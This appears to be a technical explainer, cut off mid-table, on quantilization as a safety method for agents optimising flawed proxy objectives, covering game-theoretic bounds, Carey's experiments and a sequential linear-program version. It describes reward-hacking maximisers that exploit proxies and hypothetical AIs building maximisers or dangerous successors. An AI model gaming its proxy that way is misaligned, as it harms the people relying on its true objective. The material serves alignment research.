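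The budget also determines whether the agent should quantilize. For η up to 0.1, it does best to play action 10 every time. As η grows, it adds lower actions one at a time, and from η = 4.5 upwards it should imitate ζ. In general, imitation is best once η is at least the gap between the average score under ζ and the lowest score. The game value is then the average score minus η.

### Choosing q or choosing η

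Taylor's constrained problem caps the density ratio, while Kosoy's game subtracts η from the score for each unit of it. Let F(M) be the highest expected score of any strategy whose density ratio never exceeds M. In the ten-action example, F is 5.5 at M = 1, 8 at M = 2, 8.5 at M = 2.5 and 10 at M = 10, so each further unit of M adds less. A designer who picks q sets M = 1/q directly, whereas one who picks η leaves the agent to choose the M that maximises F(M) − ηM, which is where the slope of F is η.

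The two problems are therefore almost equivalent. Any solution to the penalised problem also solves the constrained one for some q, and each q is optimal for some η. The match isn't one to one because, with finitely many actions, the curve consists of straight segments that meet at corners. At the corner M = 2.5, the slope drops from 1 to 0.6, so q = 0.4 is optimal for every η between 0.6 and 1. At η = 0.6, which is the slope of the next segment, every q from 0.3 to 0.4 is equally good.

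A designer can choose q without estimating how wrong the proxy is, but this guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 1/q times the cost of ordinary behaviour. That may be a poor guarantee if ordinary behaviour has a high cost. Choosing η instead requires an estimate of the error in the same units as U, and solving the game then gives both the fraction q and a worst-case value v.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that when a designer sets the risk level by hand, performance appears to improve as the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. This happens in the ten-action example as the designer lowers q from 1 to 0.1. The expected proxy score climbs steadily from 5.5 to 10, while the guarantee rises from 4.7 to 6.5 at q = 0.4 and then falls to 2. A designer who sees only the proxy score has no reason to stop at 0.4. An estimate of η provides a reason, but *Embedded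 Agency* also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error and where a trusted base distribution would come from.

### The bound on the true objective

The game value becomes a statement about U* once η reflects the proxy's actual error. Set

η = E_ζ[max(U − U*, 0)],

the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true objective under the base distribution. If η is positive, let C₀ = max(U − U*, 0)/η. This cost is non-negative and has mean 1 under ζ, so the adversary could have chosen it, and ηC₀ is at least as large as the true error at every action. The lower-bound proof for the template game therefore applies, and the agent's equilibrium strategy ξ has E_ξ[U*] ≥ v.

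In the ten-action example, if the average overstatement is 0.8, an agent that plays 7 to 10 has an expected true payoff of at least 6.5, however the errors are spread across the actions.

A designer who overestimates η still has a valid bound, but v is lower. If the designer uses a larger number η′ in place of η, the cost max(U − U*, 0)/η′ has mean η/η′, which is below 1, so the adversary may still choose it. Near the solution, v falls by 1/q for each unit added to η. In the example, raising η from 0.8 to 1 lowers v from 6.5 to 6.

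Larger mistakes about η affect the calculated guarantee more than the strategy's real worst case. If the designer doubles η to 1.6, the agent plays 5 to 10 and calculates a guarantee of 4.83. Since the real budget is 0.8, the real worst case of that strategy is 6.17, only 0.33 below the best possible. If the designer halves η to 0.4, the agent plays 8 to 10 and calculates a guarantee of 7.67, but the real worst case is 6.33. Both strategies are nearly as good as the equilibrium one, but the designer who underestimates η expects a higher guarantee than the strategy provides.

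A designer can estimate η by drawing actions from ζ and having people judge how far U overstates each one, but the sample can miss rare, large errors. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and U overstates it by a million. This action adds 1 to η, but a designer who checks a thousand draws has only about one chance in a thousand of seeing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 might take it once in a thousand decisions, at an expected cost of 1,000 per decision. The bound accounts for this only if the estimate of η includes the error, which the sample will almost certainly have missed.

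MIRI reports that Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, since η includes the overstatements but not any favourable errors that might offset them.

An agent that only looks for a good enough outcome might build a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to reach any threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if building a maximiser is improbable under ζ. If the base probability is one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer builds one with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds a successor. The cost bound still applies to the decision to build a successor, but η then has to include the harm the successor would do, which is harder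 to estimate than the harm from ordinary actions.

### The bits-of-selection objection

*Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring how strongly a process optimises by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it produced. The measure, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of that share's reciprocal, so landing in the top half takes one bit and landing in the top 1/1,024 takes ten. With ζ as the reference distribution, a quantilizer uses at least log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is about 1.3 for q = 0.4 and 6.6 for q = 0.01.

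The LessWrong forum's index page *Quantilization* lists a 2021 argument that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser with a bounded amount of output. The argument compares the quantilizer with a perfect optimiser that can choose only among strategies it can specify in about log₂(1/q) bits.

The optimiser does at least as well. A program can use a pseudo-random generator to list strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top fraction q, so the position of the first such strategy is probably not far above 2ⁿ. The optimiser can specify that position with a few more than n bits, then run the strategy.

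The converse assumes that the base distribution gives every n-bit strategy a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some moderate constant c. This is roughly true of random strategies in a rich enough environment. The best n-bit strategy then has enough probability to fill the top fraction 2^−(n+c) by itself, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) never plays a strategy worse than that one.

If the two agents are equivalent, quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of controlling an AI by restricting its input and output. MIRI's researchers had already considered that idea and were generally dissatisfied with it, so on this argument quantilizers are a failure.

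However, the equivalence covers only scores under U, not the error, and the cost bound depends on where the candidate strategies come from. For a humanoid robot that has to make coffee, nearly all random motor inputs leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random inputs needs an extremely small q to be useful. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, and that ζ comes from a model that imitates them. A quantilizer with q = 0.25, which applies only two bits of selection, can then do better than the people did, and its expected cost is at most four times theirs. An optimiser that applies two bits of selection without a human base distribution has no such bound.

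A bits-limited optimiser does get a similar bound if its candidates are fresh draws from ζ. *Best-of-N sampling*, a common method of this kind for language models, draws N answers from a reference model and returns the one that a learned reward function scores highest. This takes log₂ N bits of selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the density ratio of this method to the reference model is at most N. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw. The paper uses this bound to show that the learned reward's error in pairwise comparisons also grows by a factor of at most N, or 2^b for b bits of selection.

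The quantilizer makes better use of the permitted density ratio than best-of-N does. In the ten-action example with η = 0.8, the best choice of N is 3, which gives an expected score of 7.98, a maximum density ratio of 2.71 and a guarantee of 5.81. The quantilizer with q = 0.4 has a higher expected score, a lower maximum density ratio and a guarantee of 6.5.

The optimiser in the equivalence argument also loses the benefit of randomising, because it searches a fixed pseudo-random list and picks the same strategy every time. In the ten-action example, an agent that always plays the same action can guarantee at most 2, however few bits it used to choose that action. Two agents can therefore use the same number of bits and get similar scores under U but have very different guarantees.

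The objection also treats a limited optimiser as a failure in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model an agent that maximises a proxy reward over outcomes when the designer can convey only limited information about the true reward. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to produce a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They prove that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. Their result isn't about quantilizers, and a designer would still have to find out how much to constrain the agent.

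*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a related criticism, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. In the ten-action example, moving from imitation to q = 0.4 does raise the highest possible expected loss from 0.8 to 2, but it also raises the expected score from 5.5 to 8.5, so the extra risk is worth taking by the standard of the guarantee. If η were above 4.5, the extra risk would not be worth taking and the agent should imitate. The same post also objects that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. An agent that finds its actions by sampling needs about 1/q draws to get one from the top fraction q, so each additional bit of optimisation, which halves q, doubles both the computation and the limit on the expected cost.

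This doubling is where the objection is strongest. Suppose harmful actions with very high proxy scores have a total base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes one of them at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. If the task is so hard that a useful solution needs 20 bits of selection, q is about one in a million, and the quantilizer may choose a harmful action almost every time.

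## Errors in both directions: Carey's robust reward problem

The adversary in the quantilizer game can only lower scores, but a real proxy can also score an action too low. For example, a company that rates its drivers by deliveries per shift gives no credit for a shift spent servicing the brakes, though that shift may be worth more than any other. Carey looks for the strategy with the best guarantee when the error can go either way, and finds that this strategy depends on how large the error can be in each direction.

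Carey writes the true objective as

U*(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where the *implicit reward* I is whatever the designer left out of the proxy. It is negative where the proxy overstates an action and positive where the proxy understates it. The base distribution ζ comes from human demonstrations, and the agent assumes that

E_ζ[I] ≥ −k.

The reasoning behind the condition is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. In the resulting *robust reward problem*, the agent picks ξ to maximise E_ξ[U + I], and the adversary picks the worst I that meets the condition.

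The condition limits a signed average, in which gains cancel losses. The adversary can offset a large loss on one action with a gain on another. An agent that takes the action with the gain less often than people do bears the loss without the full gain. Suppose the drivers work ten kinds of shift equally often. Nine of them each cause unrecorded wear worth 1, and the tenth, servicing the brakes, has an unrecorded benefit of 9. The implicit reward then averages zero over the drivers' ordinary behaviour, so the condition allows it even when k = 0. But an agent that picks only the shifts with the most deliveries never services the brakes and loses 1 on every shift.

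### How the guarantee depends on the limits

If no action can be better than its score by more than c, a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee. To prove this, Carey turns the implicit reward into a cost. Since I is at most c, the quantity c − I is never negative, and its mean under ζ is at most k + c. A q-quantilizer raises the mean of a non-negative cost by a factor of at most 1/q, so its expected implicit reward is at least c − (k + c)/q. This gives

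E_ξ[U*] ≥ E_ξ[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The last term is the additional loss that the adversary can impose by offsetting it with gains. If c is zero, this term disappears and the problem becomes the quantilizer game with k as the error budget. Carey also proves that the adversary can limit any other strategy over the demonstrated actions to at most what some quantilizer guarantees.

In the earlier example, with ten equally likely actions scored from 1 to 10 and k = 0.8, the agent plays 7 to 10 when c = 0 and guarantees 6.5. When c = 1, the same strategy guarantees only 5, and the agent does better to play 5 to 10, which guarantees 5.5. The worst implicit reward against playing 5 to 10 adds 1 to nine of the actions and subtracts 17 from one that the agent uses. People take that bad action one time in ten, so their average implicit reward is −0.8, but the agent takes it one time in six and averages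 −2. As c grows, the agent has to stay closer to ζ, and from c = 3.7 upwards it should imitate ζ exactly, which guarantees 4.7.

Now suppose instead that losses are limited, so that I is at least −c at every action, with c larger than k, but gains can be arbitrarily large. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action then guarantees max U − c, and an imitator guarantees E_ζ[U] − k. No other strategy guarantees more than the better of these two.

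To see why, let λ be the lowest density ratio of the agent's strategy ξ. The adversary imposes the full loss c on every action, then adds the gain that pays for it to the action where the ratio is λ. We can treat ξ as a mixture that follows ζ with probability λ and some other strategy ξ′ otherwise. The guarantee is

λ(E_ζ[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(E_ξ′[U] − c).

This is an average of the imitator's guarantee and a number no higher than the maximiser's, so it can't exceed both. (Carey's theorem is worded as if it could exceed neither, but the proof supports only the weaker claim, which is enough for the conclusion.)

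A quantilizer that leaves out any action has λ = 0. The adversary puts the gain on the missing action, so the quantilizer takes the whole loss and also scores less than the maximiser. In the ten-action example with c = 3, always taking action 10 guarantees 7, while the quantilizer that plays actions 7 to 10 guarantees 5.5. With c = 6, these guarantees fall to 4 and 2.5, both below the 4.7 from imitation.

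If I has no limit in either direction, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than people do and some other action less often. The adversary can subtract a huge amount from the first and add enough to the second to leave the average under ζ unchanged. Against the quantilizer that plays 7 to 10, the adversary can take 1,000 from action 10 and give 1,000 to action 1, which keeps the average at zero but makes the quantilizer lose 250 per decision. Small departures from imitation don't help, because the adversary can make the swap larger. If the agent takes action 10 with probability 0.101 and action 1 with probability 0.099, it loses 2,000 from a swap of a million.

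| Limit on the implicit reward, with k = 0.8 | Best strategy in the ten-action example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | Play 7 to 10 | 6.5 |
| At most 1 | Play 5 to 10 | 5.5 |
| At least −3 | Always play 10 | 7 |
| At least −6 | Imitate | 4.7 |
| None | Imitate | 4.7 |

An imitator doesn't use the proxy U. So when errors have no limit in either direction, an agent that wants a guarantee under Carey's condition can't use U to choose its actions.

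### Limiting the size of the error

Taylor's worst-case version avoids this result because it limits the average absolute error, E_ζ[|U − U*|]. A gain then counts against the budget just as a loss does. The swap of 1,000 between actions 10 and 1 has an average signed error of zero but an average absolute error of 200, so a budget of 0.8 rules it out. The adversary therefore only subtracts, and the best strategy is again a quantilizer.

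The quantilizer game's error budget, which limits the average overstatement, also works. It allows actions to be better than their scores by any amount, as long as those gains don't offset losses elsewhere.

The choice between these conditions affects what the designer has to measure. Comparing a year's total proxy score with the total true value gives only the signed average. In the driver example the two totals agree, so the proxy looks perfect. Judging each kind of shift separately shows an average overstatement of 0.9, which is the number the designer needs for a quantilizer.

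A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends the method when a designer can easily specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Carey's results show how heavily this recommendation depends on the cost never being negative. That assumption is reasonable for a game with one forbidden trick, where breaking the rule makes a score worth less and nothing makes it worth more. It is harder to defend for open-ended work, because people have many useful habits, such as checking for mistakes, that a proxy may undervalue and a quantilizer may drop.

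### Discarding the top-ranked actions

In all these games, a quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring action. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question on LessWrong, asks why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th. When only the average error is limited, either change lowers the guarantee. But this can change if the designer knows that errors grow quickly with the score.

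Suppose that in the ten-action example the proxy may overstate action 10 by up to 6, in addition to the errors that use up the budget of 0.8. The agent should then treat action 10 as if it scored 4. Playing actions 7 to 10 then guarantees only 5, and the best option is to play actions 6 to 9, which guarantees 5.5. The agent is still a quantilizer, but it ranks actions by a more pessimistic score.

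Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, derives a cut-off from a different kind of limit. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead of a single proxy. The designer tests this distribution on ordinary behaviour and obtains a bound B on the average of −log φ, where φ is the probability density it assigns to the true value of each policy. Gillen then adds a constant to make −log φ non-negative. By the usual argument, the average grows by a factor of at most 1/q when the agent departs from ordinary behaviour. The adversary may choose any utility function within this enlarged limit.

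This limit counts an error in proportion to how surprising it is. Where the estimate is precise, even a small overstatement uses up much of the limit, but where the estimate is noisy, the true value can be far lower while using up little of it. If the noise is worst among the top-ranked policies, the agent can gain by leaving them out, and in some of Gillen's numerical examples it does. But a commenter on the post points out that almost any regulariser is optimal for some robust problem, so the case for a cut-off depends on whether errors behave as the limit assumes.

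A Bayesian can reach a similar conclusion without an adversary. Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, calculated the expected true value of an action given its proxy score. In one example, true values are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation that varies between actions, averaging about 3.3. A very high score then mostly indicates a large error. The expected true value is highest for scores fairly close to zero and falls back towards the overall average for very high scores. In other examples, where true values and errors had the same standard deviation, the expected true value kept rising with the score unless the errors had sufficiently heavy tails, heavier than those of the true values.

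Someone who knows these distributions can calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile, without needing to randomise. However, according to one answer to the LessWrong question, the calculation is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. According to another, a cut-off is acceptable for a task like stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough, but not for curing cancer, which requires behaviour that is rare among people.

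*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, on the premise that the learned reward is accurate only for typical answers. The method samples answers as usual, subtracts a penalty from the rewards of uncertain ones, and picks the answer with the highest adjusted reward. An unusual answer with the highest raw reward can therefore lose to a more typical one.

### Carey's experiments

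In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three standard reinforcement-learning tasks with altered rewards. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to climb to a finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The third task is the Atari game Video Pinball.

| Task | Proxy | True objective | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right at each step | −1 for each step taken | 901 |
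| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Duration of the episode plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | 380 |

(The Hopper total may be a slip, since the counts for the two people who played, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735.)

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to predict the player's actions in them. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each with five random seeds, although the methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. The baselines were an imitator, trained in the same way on all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy. The reinforcement learner used SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball.

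The maximisers got high proxy rewards but did badly on the true objective in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every task.

The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the one with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The code's description (Ecosyste.ms, *Quantilizers*) explicitly says that it outperformed imitation on all three tasks, which the results don't support.

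The results are nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because its implicit reward is a penalty, so it never rises above zero. But the success came in Hopper, where Carey sets no limit on the implicit reward and the guarantee therefore doesn't apply.

But a missing guarantee doesn't mean the worst case will happen. Among the human players in Hopper, leaning forward correlated with better performance, so the top 1% by lean was a better group to imitate.

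In Video Pinball, the networks may not have been close enough to true quantilizers for the guarantee to apply. Carey notes that the networks learned from a sample of the base distribution and only approximated the selected behaviour. With q = 0.01, the network had about four games of pinball to learn from, compared with about 38 Hopper episodes. A true quantilizer's expected proxy score never falls as q gets smaller. The proxy reward rose in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so the Video Pinball result is weak evidence against the theory. Mountain Car gives better evidence about the proxy, because selection raised the proxy reward there without improving on imitation under the true objective.

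The choice of q also matters, because even an exact quantilizer can have a worse guarantee than imitation if q is too small, as happens at q = 0.1 in the ten-action example. Carey tried fixed values of q and did not derive them from an estimate of k.

Benjamin Kolb and four colleagues ran a later test at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, between January and April 2025. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb proposed sampling whole sequences of actions from a reference policy, keeping only those whose total proxy reward exceeds a threshold. To make this practical for a learning algorithm, he suggested smoothly capping the reward at the threshold, so that the agent gains almost nothing by exceeding it. The baseline was KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the common method of maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

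The team had trouble finding tasks with a suitable reference policy and settled on one multistep task and one language-model task. According to the camp's summary, the team's versions of quantilization beat the baseline in both, but the summary doesn't say by how much. That baseline is a harder comparison than Carey's unregularised maximisers, but the summary includes no comparison with pure imitation, which quantilizers had clearly beaten only in Hopper.

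## Quantilization in a sequential decision problem

A quantilizer's cost bound covers a single decision, but most agents make a series of decisions, each of which can change the situation they face next. Quantilizing each decision separately is easier than quantilizing the whole course of action, but it can multiply the expected cost. Kosoy's 2018 version of the game treats the whole course of action as one strategy and can still be solved efficiently, provided that the proxy's errors depend on the situations the agent gets into and not on how it got there.

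### How separate decisions multiply the cost

Quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI mentioned, because the density ratios multiply across decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of n independent decisions with fraction q, each action can be 1/q times as likely as under ζ, so a particular sequence of n actions can be (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. An adversary that puts its whole cost on that sequence raises the expected cost by the same factor.

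Taylor's example has two rounds. In each round the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and ζ is uniform. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each round separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Under ζ, both numbers are that high with probability 1/64, so if the whole cost falls on such pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that under ζ. An agent that quantilizes the two rounds together draws from the top eighth of pairs, those that sum to at least 1.5. Its expected cost is at most eight times that under ζ, but its average total score is 1.67 instead of 1.88.

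The problem gets worse as the number of decisions grows. To keep the expected cost of 100 decisions within 10 times that of ζ, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately has to hold each density ratio to about 1.02, so it hardly departs from ζ.

Taylor also considered assuming that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each round, which removes the problem. Each round's expected cost then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. But she warned that this assumption can fail badly. In her example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a fair coin. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Suppose the AI's orders spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Each order is only twice as likely as under the coin, so the additive assumption puts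 the expected cost at no more than twice the coin's. Yet the coin would almost never produce that sequence, and the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. Taylor didn't expect separate quantilizing to lead to this particular outcome, but she wanted a condition on costs that would rule it out and still allow something like separate quantilizing.

### States, policies and occupancy measures

In Taylor's example, an action in one round has no effect on the next. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) allows for such effects. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a reward R(s) for each state s. The distribution ζ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state, and T(t|s,a) is the probability of moving to state t when the agent takes action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

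A policy π can depend on the whole history of states. A *Markov policy* depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far, and a *stationary policy* depends only on the current state.

Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, the reward at step n has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, counting the first step as step 0. These weights add up to 1, so the value of a run is a weighted average of its rewards.

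Suppose an agent starts in a state worth 0 and moves to one of three other states, where it stays permanently. States 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 respectively at every step. If λ = 1/2, the first step has weight 1/2 and all later steps together have the other 1/2, so an agent that goes to state 3 gets a value of 1.5.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state:

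Z_π(s) = (1 − λ) · the sum over n of λⁿ · Pr(the agent is in s at step n).

It is also the probability that the run ends in s if every step has a probability of 1 − λ of being the last. The expected value of a policy is

E_π[R] = the sum over states s of Z_π(s) · R(s),

so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected value, whatever the rewards are.

In the sequential game, the base distribution comes from a *reference policy* σ, such as a model of what people do. Suppose that in the example σ moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its occupancy measure is then 0.5 for the start state and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for states 1, 2 and 3. Its expected value is 0.75.

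### Costs attached to states

Kosoy assumes that the cost, like the reward, depends on the state. The adversary picks a cost C(s) for each state, and the agent loses ηC(s) whenever it is there:

max_π min_C E_π[R − ηC], where C ≥ 0 and E_σ[C] ≤ 1.

This is the one-shot quantilizer game with occupancy measures in place of distributions over actions. The adversary again does best to spend its whole budget where the ratio is highest, so the agent maximises

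E_π[R] − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

As before, the agent has no guarantee if it spends any time in a state that σ never visits, and copying σ guarantees E_σ[R] − η.

If the agent could choose any distribution over states, it would quantilize Z_σ. In the example with η = 0.1, it would spend three quarters of its time in state 2 and one quarter in state 3, which would guarantee 1.75. No policy can do that, because every policy puts half the weight on the start state. The agent must choose among the occupancy measures that the transitions allow, and the best of these is generally not a top fraction of the reference policy's states.

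Attaching costs to states matters because many sequences of actions can lead to the same state. Suppose σ steps left or right on each of ten fair coin tosses, and the state records the number of steps so far and how many went right. An agent that alternates between right and left always follows a sequence that σ follows once in 1,024 runs. If costs could depend on the sequence, the agent's expected cost could be 1,024 times that of σ. But 252 of the 1,024 sequences have five steps to the right, so the agent is only about 4.1 times as likely as σ to end in that state, and the ratio is no higher for any earlier state.

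Ratios still multiply when the agent heads for a rare state. If it always steps right, each step is only twice as likely as under σ, but σ reaches the final state in one of every 1,024 runs on average. A designer who quantilized each step with q = 1/2 would get this behaviour whenever the proxy favoured stepping right, and might wrongly expect the cost to at most double. Kosoy's game uses the ratio at the state itself, which includes the full factor of 1,024.

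Whether the game protects against Taylor's trading AI depends on what the state records. If it includes the contents of the other computer's file, the coin almost never reaches the dangerous file, so the ratio is enormous and the agent avoids it. If the state records only the number of shares held, no cost on states can represent the harm, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Treating the whole history as the state allows for every possible cost, but it brings back the multiplied ratios, so the agent has to stay very close to σ. The designer therefore needs a state description just detailed enough to capture the proxy's errors.

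The game value bounds the true objective under a similar condition to the one-shot game's. Suppose the true value of a run is also a discounted sum, with a true reward R*(s) for each state, and set

η = E_σ[max(R − R*, 0)].

By the same argument as before, the agent's expected true value is then at least the game value. A designer can estimate η by having people judge the states that σ visits, giving less weight to later states.

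### Solving the example

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the agent moves to states 1, 2 and 3. It spends half its weighted time in the state it moves to, as σ does, so the halves cancel in the ratios. With η = 0.1, the guarantee is

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃)/2 − 0.1 · max(p₁/0.6, p₂/0.3, p₃/0.1).

If the highest ratio may be at most M, the agent should give state 3 as much probability as M allows, then do the same for state 2, and leave the rest to state 1. As M rises from 1 to 2.5, the agent can move probability from state 1 to the better states, which adds 0.25 to its expected reward for each unit of M. This is more than the penalty of 0.1 per unit. At M = 2.5, state 1 has no probability left, so raising M further only lets the agent move probability from state 2 to state 3. That adds 0.05 per unit, which is less than the penalty. The best policy therefore goes to state 2 with probability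 0.75 and state 3 with probability 0.25.

| Policy | Expected reward | Highest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference policy | 0.75 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Always state 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Always state 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Always state 3 (maximising) | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| State 2 with probability 0.75, state 3 with 0.25 | 1.125 | 2.5 | 0.875 |

The adversary's best choice, a cost of 2.5 on state 2 and 12.5 on state 3, shows that no policy does better. Its average under σ is 0.15 · 2.5 + 0.05 · 12.5 = 1, which is allowed. This cost reduces the value of state 2 by 0.25 and of state 3 by 1.25, so both are worth 1.75, while state 1 is still worth 1. An agent that spends half its weighted time in one of these states can earn at most 0.875. This equals the guarantee, so the two strategies form a saddle point with v = 0.875.

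Suppose state 3 is really worth only 1. The proxy overstates it by 2, and σ spends 0.05 of its time there, so the average overstatement under σ is exactly the 0.1 the designer allowed for. Under the true rewards, the safe policy earns 0.875, σ earns 0.65 and the maximiser earns 0.5, and each of these equals the policy's guarantee. If the proxy is right, the safe policy earns 1.125 and the maximiser 1.5.

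### The form of the best policy

Kosoy proves that a best policy always exists, even though the agent can choose from policies that depend on the whole history. Such a policy assigns a distribution over actions to every finite history. The set of distributions over finitely many actions is compact, and the set of all policies is a product of such sets, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The occupancy measure changes continuously with the policy because discounting gives little weight to the distant future. The guarantee can jump only at a policy that avoids some state σ never visits, and the jump is upwards because policies that spend any time in that state have no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore upper semicontinuous and reaches its maximum.

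To apply Sion's theorem, Kosoy instead has the agent draw a deterministic policy at random at the beginning and follow it throughout. The distributions over deterministic policies form a convex, compact set, and the payoff is linear in these distributions and in C, so the maximin and minimax values are equal.

Drawing a whole policy at the start produces the same occupancy measures as randomising along the way. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "always left" and "always right" behaves like one that tosses a coin on its first step and repeats the result on every later step. The theorem therefore covers every policy. It also simplifies the adversary's problem, because once the adversary commits to C, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with known rewards R − ηC.

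The agent doesn't need to remember its history. Given any best policy π*, we can build a Markov policy that acts in state s at step n with the average action probabilities of π* over all the histories that lead to s at that step. Both policies start with the same distribution over states. If they have the same distribution at step n, they take each action in each state with the same probability, so they have the same distribution at step n + 1. By induction, their state and action distributions match at every step, so their guarantees are equal.

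With the geometric weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, the agent can ignore the step number as well. A policy's occupancy measure satisfies

Z(t) = (1 − λ)ζ₀(t) + λ · the sum over s and a of Z(s) · π(a|s) · T(t|s,a).

The first term is the weight of starting in t, and the second is the weight of arriving there from the previous step. We can build a stationary policy by averaging the Markov policy's action probabilities in each state s over steps, weighting each step by its discount and by the probability of being in s at that step. The Markov policy's occupancy measure satisfies the equation with these averaged probabilities. The equation has only one solution for any stationary policy, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure. This argument fails with other discount weights, such as when the run ends at a fixed step, and the agent may then need to know how many steps it has taken.

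The best policy may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the example, the best deterministic policy always goes to state 2 and guarantees only 0.67.

Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state can also depend on where the run began. Suppose half of all runs in the example now begin directly in state 3. The reference policy then spends 0.525 of its time in state 3, up from 0.05. An agent that always moves there from the start state spends 0.75 of its time in state 3, which is only 1.43 times as much. This policy guarantees 2.11, more than any other, so the agent no longer randomises in the start state. Its options there and the behaviour of σ haven't changed, but a large cost on state 3 now uses up far more of the adversary's budget.

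This dependence on the beginning of the run matters for an agent that recalculates as it goes. If it solves a new game from each state it reaches, it compares itself with a reference policy that starts from that state, so the comparison leaves out how unusual it was to get there. The ratios from successive games can then multiply, as they do when an agent quantilizes every step separately.

### The linear program

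Kosoy reduces the agent's problem to a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The variables are v and, for every state s and action a, φ(s,a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s taking a. The program maximises v subject to these constraints:

1. φ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.
2. The sum over s and a of φ(s,a) is 1.
3. For every state t, (the sum over a of φ(t,a)) − λ · (the sum over s and a of T(t|s,a) · φ(s,a)) = (1 − λ)ζ₀(t).
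4. φ(s,a) = 0 for every a and every state s with Z_σ(s) = 0.
5. For every state s with Z_σ(s) > 0, v ≤ (the sum over t and a of R(t) · φ(t,a)) − (η/Z_σ(s)) · (the sum over a of φ(s,a)).

Constraints 1 to 3 ensure that some policy produces φ. Constraint 2 follows from summing constraint 3 over all states. Constraint 4 keeps the agent out of states where the adversary could impose an unlimited cost. The right-hand side of constraint 5 is the agent's payoff if the adversary spends its whole budget on s. Any other way of spending the budget gives a weighted average of these payoffs, so the largest v that satisfies constraint 5 for every state is the payoff the agent is guaranteed.

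The solution gives the policy directly:

π(a|s) = φ(s,a) / (the sum over b of φ(s,b)).

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches s and its choice there doesn't matter.

In the example, φ is 0.375 for moving from the start state to state 2 and 0.125 for moving to state 3. The expected reward is 1.125, and constraint 5 gives these limits:

| State | Share of time under σ | Share under the safe policy | Ratio | Limit on v |
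|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.025 |
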